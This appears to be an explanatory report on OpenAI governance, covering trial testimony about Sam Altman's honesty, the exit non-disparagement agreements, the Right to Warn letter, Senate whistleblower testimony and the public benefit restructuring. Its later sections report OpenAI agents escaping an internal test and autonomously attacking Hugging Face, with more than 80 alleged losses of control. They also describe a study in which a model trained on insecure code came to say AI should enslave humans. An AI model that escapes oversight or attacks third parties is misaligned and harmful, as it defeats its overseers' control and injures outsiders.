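Murati gave the most specific evidence of a false statement by Altman. She testified that he told her the legal department had decided that a model OpenAI was preparing to release did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. *The New Yorker* has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* records that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked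 Murati whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

This matters because the safety committee could examine only the models sent to it. Murati described the difference between Altman and Kwon as a "misalignment", which leaves some room for a misunderstanding. Her testimony is about what Altman told her and does not by itself prove that the model went unreviewed. But Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the committee's review, and that Altman had told the directors it needed none. Schizer, asked to assume that this was true, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

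Other testimony was about Altman's character. Asked whether he had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She said that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and set executives against each other. By her account, after his return he still told people what he thought they wanted to hear, as Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also described a "toxic culture" in which other people at OpenAI copied his dishonesty.

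Altman denied it, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When he answered a similar question with "I believe so", Molo challenged the phrase and Altman changed his answer to "yes", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. He repeatedly said he had not seen the testimony of the former colleagues Molo quoted. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the line of questioning character assassination.

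Achiam testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. His testimony appears sincere, but it is weak evidence against the charge that Altman told different people different things, because he could have done so and still have been honest with many of them. Molo cited eight witnesses who had accused Altman of misleading or lying to people, but these were not eight independent accounts, since one witness was Musk and several others had worked together and were describing the same few months.

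OpenAI also attacked Musk's motives. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. If so, Musk was a poor champion for independent oversight of AI. This does not make Murati's or McCauley's testimony less likely to be true, since neither was asking for control.

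### Altman's investments and what he told the Senate

Documents shown at the trial revealed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. One was Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet generated electricity at scale. Zilis testified about a proposal for OpenAI to buy large amounts of energy from Helion. Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote, but she thought the deal was "super out of left field" compared with others the board had considered.

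The danger here is an agency problem. If a chief executive owned 30% of a supplier and none of his own company, and the company overpaid the supplier by $100m, he would gain up to $30m and bear none of the loss. Staying out of the vote reduces the danger but does not remove it, because he can still influence which deals reach the board and what his staff say about them. Altman testified that he generally stood aside when he might have a conflict. Taylor called him forthright about these interests and said Altman had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its policy.

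These holdings change how one of Altman's best-known statements reads. When he testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance, had "no equity in OpenAI" and did the job because he loved it.

Altman held no shares in OpenAI directly, and took none when it later became a public benefit corporation. But in a podcast interview in December 2024 he acknowledged a tiny indirect holding through an old fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and said he had once had another through the investment firm Sequoia. These amounts were too small to matter much to a man of his wealth. More importantly, he had not mentioned that he could profit from OpenAI's dealings with other companies. Kennedy had not asked about that, so the answer was not a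 lie, but a senator who heard it would probably have concluded that Altman had no money at stake in OpenAI's decisions.

At the same hearing, Altman asked Congress to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. He also wanted independent experts to audit the models. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. In May 2025, two years after the hearing, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for the United States to require government approval before companies could release AI models.

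The opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with what Altman said in 2023, when he asked for a national agency rather than fifty state laws. But his 2025 testimony against prior approval conflicts with his earlier support for licensing, because a company would have needed the licence before building or releasing a model. Altman may have changed his mind for honest reasons. Chinese companies had nearly caught up by then, and he argued that slow approvals would give them the lead. A change of policy is not evidence of dishonesty in the way that a false statement about a safety review would be. Still, senators who were reassured in 2023 by his willingness to accept a licence had no way to hold him to it.

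### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that the law allowed him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed the case in August 2024, so the jurors had to decide whether his alleged injuries came before the cutoff date for each claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoffs as August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment, and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which he added later. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he was close enough to the company to have known much earlier, and the jurors agreed.

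Under the verdict form, jurors who answered "yes" to the questions about timing were to skip the questions about whether anyone had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. The completed form shows that they answered only the timing questions (The Decoder, 2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission or whether Altman is honest. The trial also did not settle how dangerous OpenAI's models are. The Los Angeles Times reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about that.

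The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims as untimely. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors made no finding about Musk's motives.

The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. He could not appeal immediately, because a party can normally appeal only when a case is over, and other claims in the case, mostly about competition law, were still undecided. On 19 May his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that, as of 10 August, she had not done so and Musk had filed no notice of appeal. xAI's appeal against OpenAI in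 the same court of appeals is a separate case about trade secrets.

In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute, including the claims about competition and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. If the two sides settle, no court will rule in this case on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable mission.

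## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Several former OpenAI executives and directors described Altman's conduct in detail only when a lawsuit required them to testify. Until May 2024, most former employees risked losing much of what they had earned at OpenAI if they criticised the company in public.

### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff largely in profit-sharing units that vested, or became theirs, gradually. People in Silicon Valley normally regard vested equity as their own, like salary already paid. On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement put this equity at risk. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the main passage on his blog. Departing employees had to promise not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and could not even acknowledge that the agreement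 existed. If they refused to sign, or later broke their promise, they could lose all their vested equity.

Five days later Vox published some of the documents. The standard letter gave employees 60 days to sign or lose their units, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". A California employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

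When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional chances for a private company's staff to sell their equity. Without that option, his units might be worth nothing to him for years, so OpenAI could deprive him of the money while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

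Many companies offer departing staff extra pay for promising not to criticise them, and employees can decline. OpenAI offered no extra pay, and departing staff who refused to sign risked losing vested equity they already owned.

### Why a ban on criticism silences more than secrecy

An engineer who has signed only a secrecy clause can't reveal an unpublished test result, but she can call the company's public safety report inadequate or say that she left because she no longer trusted the chief executive. A non-disparagement clause forbids both statements but still lets her praise the company, so the public hears from satisfied former employees and not from worried ones. Outsiders can't tell whether five or fifty of every hundred people who leave have serious concerns.

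OpenAI's agreement was also secret, which made former employees' silence harder to interpret. Before May 2024, hardly anyone outside the company knew to ask whether they were free to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, compares the agreement with secret government orders for customers' data. Some internet companies used to state on their websites that they had never received such an order, and would delete the sentence if one arrived. Former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI can likewise say so, and readers can draw conclusions about those who don't.

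William Saunders worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in February 2024 and, when asked why, answered "no comment", according to the blog post *OpenAI Exodus*. Seven months later, after OpenAI had dropped the clause, he explained his reasons to the Senate.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. Press reports valued the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2m, and *OpenAI Exodus* says it made up 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had about $350,000 left.

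On financial grounds alone, he should have signed. One more critic was unlikely to change OpenAI, and he would bear the whole cost of his criticism while any benefit went to the public. Each employee does better by leaving the criticism to a colleague, even though everyone gains if somebody speaks. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, another forum post, defended those who signed on similar grounds, arguing that most of them gave up only the chance to post criticism that few people would read.

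Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he couldn't publish OpenAI's secrets. But he had never promised to hide the exit agreement, and his refusal to sign it helped make it public. OpenAI backed down a month later, so he kept his equity, though he could not have known that would happen when he refused. He has continued to criticise the industry, including in testimony in New York in 2026.

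### What Altman said he knew

On 18 May, the day after the first report, Altman apologised on social media. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the exit documents should never have mentioned the possibility. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

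Four senior people at OpenAI had signed the documents that Vox published. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, signed the letter that made employees' units conditional on signing a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman signed in three places on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that held staff equity. The incorporation documents allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and to decide who could sell in tender offers.

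Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concludes that the papers suggest Altman did know. His signature is weaker evidence of this than Gizmodo implies, because chief executives may not read every clause of the long documents lawyers draft for them. But if Altman told the truth, he approved sweeping powers over his colleagues' earnings without noticing, which is a failure of competence rather than honesty. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, since the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence.

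Staff questioned Altman and other executives on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

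That exception explains why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company freed "a majority" of past employees, not all of them. The exception is defensible because a person with a mutual agreement is also protected from criticism. But senior people are probably more likely to negotiate such terms, and they tend to know the most. OpenAI's first concessions also did not limit its power over tender offers, but in June 2024 it promised current and former staff equal treatment in those sales.

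### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

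It asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with these bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
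4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signatories asked for broader protection than existing whistleblower law provides because that law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. A company that releases a powerful model after a week of hurried testing may endanger people without breaking any law, and an employee who reports this may have no protection. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would extend protection to some such reports.

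### Objections to the letter

A company that has spent billions developing a model can lose its lead if a former employee describes how it did so. The letter addresses this risk by excluding trade secrets from its third principle. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Mitchell (2024) adds that disclosure doesn't have to mean publication. The company can show details of its training data to a few trusted people who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

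Publication can also create a security risk, because an attacker could use an account of how a model helped plan a biological attack or a description of a gap in the company's defences. The signatories accept that staff should use confidential channels first and avoid releasing information unnecessarily. But they reserve the right to go public if no adequate channel exists or the channels have failed, and they do not say who decides when that is so. If the board investigated and rejected an employee's complaint, he might sincerely believe that the process had failed, even though he was wrong about the danger.

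The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and had recently formed a safety committee that included Altman. Neither would satisfy the second principle, which requires a way to raise concerns with people outside the company. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns.

The letter also raised an alarm without describing an accident, a concealed test result or a dangerous model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised this problem in its title, and the commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* thought that even Kokotajlo had little safety information the world needed. The signatories answered that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. This may be true, but people with no evidence could say the same. The proposal for an independent expert body is a better answer, because the body could examine the evidence without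 publishing it.

Kokotajlo did give the press a concrete example. He said Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI approved it. According to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the test when they asked Altman in August how OpenAI treated whistleblowers. Toner later testified in court about a similar lapse.

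### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some OpenAI whistleblowers argued that the company's agreements already broke the law. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and their lawyers wrote to its chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports their claims that the agreements prohibited staff from telling the regulator about securities violations and made them give up any reward for doing so. Nicodemus, in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, adds the claim that staff had to tell OpenAI about their contacts with government regulators.

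An agreement of this kind could be illegal even if OpenAI never sued anybody, because the commission's rules prohibit companies from impeding people who want to report a possible securities violation, and reading such a clause may be enough to keep an employee silent. Giving up rewards matters because the commission pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties, which can compensate them for a ruined career. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers wanted an investigation and a fine for every improper agreement.

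OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to Legal Dive. A separate policy may not reassure someone whose contract appears to forbid those disclosures. The claims remain allegations, and the commission does not usually say whether it is investigating a company.

The securities rule is also narrower than the letter's demands. It protects employees who report that a company has deceived its investors, so it would cover a report about a safety problem only if the company had deceived investors about that problem.

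Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have "a chilling effect" on people's right to speak up, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask about the agreements, and said he was concerned that they might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to the government. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that five other senators had already asked OpenAI for information about its safety work.

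### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. By his account, he shared the memo with some of the directors after a serious security incident. OpenAI's leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

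OpenAI dismissed him for leaking. He said the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said that colleagues often did this, and that the company told him the memo to the board was a major reason for the dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

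Sending an internal document to outsiders is a normal ground for dismissal, so OpenAI had a plausible reason to dismiss Aschenbrenner. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had done the same thing but never complained to the board. The formal warning and the leaked document would help to settle this, but neither side has published them. Aschenbrenner also had reason to care how people saw him, because he was publishing a long essay about AI and starting an investment firm at the time. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for telling the directors about a danger, only months after Altman's dismissal had shown how little the board knew about the company.

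### What four insiders told the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Saunders, Toner, Mitchell and David Evan Harris, a former Facebook and Meta employee. All four wanted more regulation, so the panel was not balanced. Their statements mixed firsthand observations with predictions.

Saunders (2024) made the most serious first-hand claim in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He said he and hundreds of other engineers could, for long periods, have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This supports Aschenbrenner's general complaint about security, although it does not show why OpenAI dismissed him. Saunders also said the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing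 power.

Some of his other statements were second-hand. He said OpenAI's newest system, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had already published that finding, and it announced o1 seven months after he left. He also said o1 had won a gold medal in an international programming competition, but it had passed the gold-medal score only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 answers per problem, far more than the rules allow. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a gold-medal score under the normal limits.

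Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told senators that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She reported that people inside the leading companies take AGI entirely seriously, and that some expect it within one to three years. She was less specific in claiming that launch dates determine how much safety work gets done, attributing this only to "some companies".

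Mitchell knew directly about incentives at Google, where promotions and pay rises encouraged staff to launch as many products as possible but did not reward them for preventing scandals. She and her colleagues adapted by turning safety documentation into something they could launch, the model card. She also called existing whistleblower protections "virtually meaningless", because a company that can dismiss staff at will can always give another reason for dismissing them. This is a legal judgement, and Mitchell is not a lawyer. Her own departure from Google is also in dispute, but her argument describes the difficulty with Aschenbrenner's case well.

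Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, said that the civic integrity and responsible AI teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. He also said he had repeatedly seen technology lobbyists persuade legislators to change "shall" to "may", which makes a legal duty optional. As evidence that self-regulation fails, he said that Facebook reduced viral videos in 2018 and lost users to TikTok. This is more an interpretation than an observation. The documents Haugen disclosed show that the 2018 change also rewarded outrage, so it was not simply a responsible measure.

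### How their predictions have fared

Saunders thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, that is, by September 2027. Toner said she did not know how long human-level AI would take, but considered it a real possibility within a decade or two. Neither period has ended. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of machine reasoning, said it was not claiming the model was AGI, although Astra had scored 99.9% on one version of the test.

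Saunders also warned that AGI could carry out cyberattacks on its own. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a security test in July 2026. The attack was autonomous but not catastrophic. It also supports Toner's warning that existing safety methods were unlikely to hold up as AI systems became more capable.

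Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological weapons, but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel ones. Saunders's prediction that OpenAI would miss dangerous capabilities is harder to assess, because outsiders learn of a missed capability only when someone uses it. OpenAI did identify Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities before release.

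Harris listed several capabilities open to misuse that he said companies had not yet released, including realistic real-time deepfakes. But *Wired* had reported in April 2024 that romance scammers were already changing their faces during video calls. Around the end of 2025, Grok made sexualised images of real women and children, which was close to the automated sextortion he predicted but not the same. His warning about hundreds of thousands of independent chatbots spreading malicious views is hard to check because a successful campaign would look like ordinary people talking.

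Mitchell's main prediction was that careful study of training data would let developers foresee what a model will do, and that dangerous behaviour is most likely when the data contain something similar. Research since then has partly supported her. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, and the models remained poor at the subject even after considerable further training on it. But few developers would have foreseen the results of *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by looking at the training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AI should enslave humans.

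## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation

About a year after OpenAI's nonprofit board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, the company announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to reconsider. In October 2025, they accepted a structure in which the nonprofit still chooses the company's directors and can overrule them on safety. On most other questions, the directors may now weigh the mission against investors' returns.

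### From capped profits to ordinary shares

Under OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's board had to put ahead of profit the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the board could have decided never to sell AGI.

Investors wanted OpenAI to have a more conventional corporate structure. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that OpenAI raised $6.6bn in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a company with ordinary shares and uncapped profits. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business and a separate nonprofit fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

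Former employees and outside lawyers organised against the plan under the name Not For Private Gain. In April 2025, the group argued in *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, whoever built it, and that giving up control would breach the nonprofit's duty to the public. In early May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Later that month, in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it complied with the law and that many of its opponents' legal arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly.

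The critics replied that control over appointments was not enough. Unless the new company's founding document required it, Not For Private Gain warned, its directors would have no primary duty to the mission. The attorneys general later imposed that duty, but only for safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the three arrangements:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
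|---|---|---|---|
| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, according to press reports | 26%, plus a possible later increase |

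### Who owns the company and who controls it

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that when the deal closed, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130bn. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and let it remove any of them at any time. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 divided by 74). If sales of new shares reduced its stake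 to 15%, they would need 78%.

The Foundation's formal control is strong, though less secure than Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, where the other shareholders cannot remove any director against his will. A bigger weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves to remove that board for neglecting the mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

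### The conditions and who can enforce them

The attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Together the two officials obtained about 20 commitments. California's are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are largely the same.

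| Commitment | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | The Foundation, by replacing directors; either attorney general, in court |
| A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee, under a contract with the company; either attorney general, if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty |
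| The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself | The Foundation, by refusing; the attorneys general get 21 days' notice and can go to court |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Either attorney general, in court |
| Foundation directors meet officials twice a year, and senior executives meet them quarterly | Either attorney general, in court |

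California can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine any transaction that requires notice. Disputes over its memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach and gives no rights to employees or the public. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. Enforcement therefore depends largely on these two elected officials and their successors.

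California's officials also have reasons to be lenient. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), venture capital for AI also helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the safety committee may do

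The Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can stop a release even when the model meets OpenAI's risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote and receives all the safety information its directors receive.

The value of that last right depends on what executives tell the directors. Helen Toner, then a director, learned from Twitter in 2022 that ChatGPT had been released, and a chair with the same rights would have known no more than she did.

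The committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. The scope of this right depends on a board resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published. The memorandum expressly lets the committee halt releases. It is less clear on whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test, which can also be dangerous.

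### What a public benefit corporation must do

Without these extra conditions, OpenAI's legal form would restrain it very little. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Courts will accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that favours profit in nearly every hard case can usually meet that test.

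Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852bn, a 2% stake was worth about $17bn. Someone harmed by a product can still sue over the harm, but not over the company's neglect of its public purpose.

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, and no widely known judgment has held that a board breached its duty to balance profit with the public benefit. This is unsurprising, because shareholders seldom have a financial reason to sue a company for pursuing profit too eagerly. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception, since it exists to serve the mission and owns enough shares to sue. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing over their own decisions.

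Delaware also doesn't require public benefit corporations to report publicly on their purpose, but OpenAI must because the attorneys general insisted on it. Their conditions also make OpenAI's purpose harder to abandon than that of Elon Musk's xAI, which dropped its purpose without announcing it. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval and would have to give both attorneys general three weeks' notice.

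### Did the mission lose its legal force?

OpenAI's main argument for the conversion is that it could not raise enough money under its old structure. It says the new structure lets it raise capital and attract staff while the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps control. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, adds that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, much of the nonprofit's potential wealth lay in profits above the caps, which it might have waited decades to receive. By September 2026 the Foundation's shares were worth nearly $200bn, and it had announced plans to spend at least $1bn within a year.

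Not For Private Gain judged the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan but still a loss for the public. Its most persuasive objection is to the limits of the mission-only rule, which requires directors to ignore shareholders' returns when deciding whether a model is safe to release but lets them consider those returns when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law. The need for capital explains why OpenAI wanted to sell ordinary shares with uncapped profits. It is a weaker explanation for letting directors weigh profit when they lobby, although some investors would probably have paid less for shares in a company that ignored their interests on more questions.

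OpenAI also gave up the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI. OpenAI kept its charter, in which it promises to stop competing with and start helping a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. But this promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

The Foundation's financial terms may also encourage haste, because the organisation that is supposed to stop dangerous releases would gain from very rapid growth. The Foundation will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth $130bn when the deal closed, which valued OpenAI at about $500bn. A tenfold rise would therefore value the company at about $5tn, before allowing for new shares.

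### The safety committee in 2026

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Its requests for more information had caused other delays, and the company had not resisted. This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives have already decided. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers.

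Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The power to block releases could not have prevented this, because the company was still testing one of the models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier escapes or had approved the testing arrangements.

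The committee may also lack the staff to supervise a company of this size. Its members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them, and it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with the attorneys general's conditions, which give the Foundation the final decision on safety.

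In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In September Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board, six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who was not on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of OpenAI, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. That judgement is a little harsh, because Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a new director with relevant expertise, which Christiano has.

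### What the attorneys general did

Both officials subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served his subpoena at the end of September. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served its investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring.

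On 16 November California sued both the Foundation and the company. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

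OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

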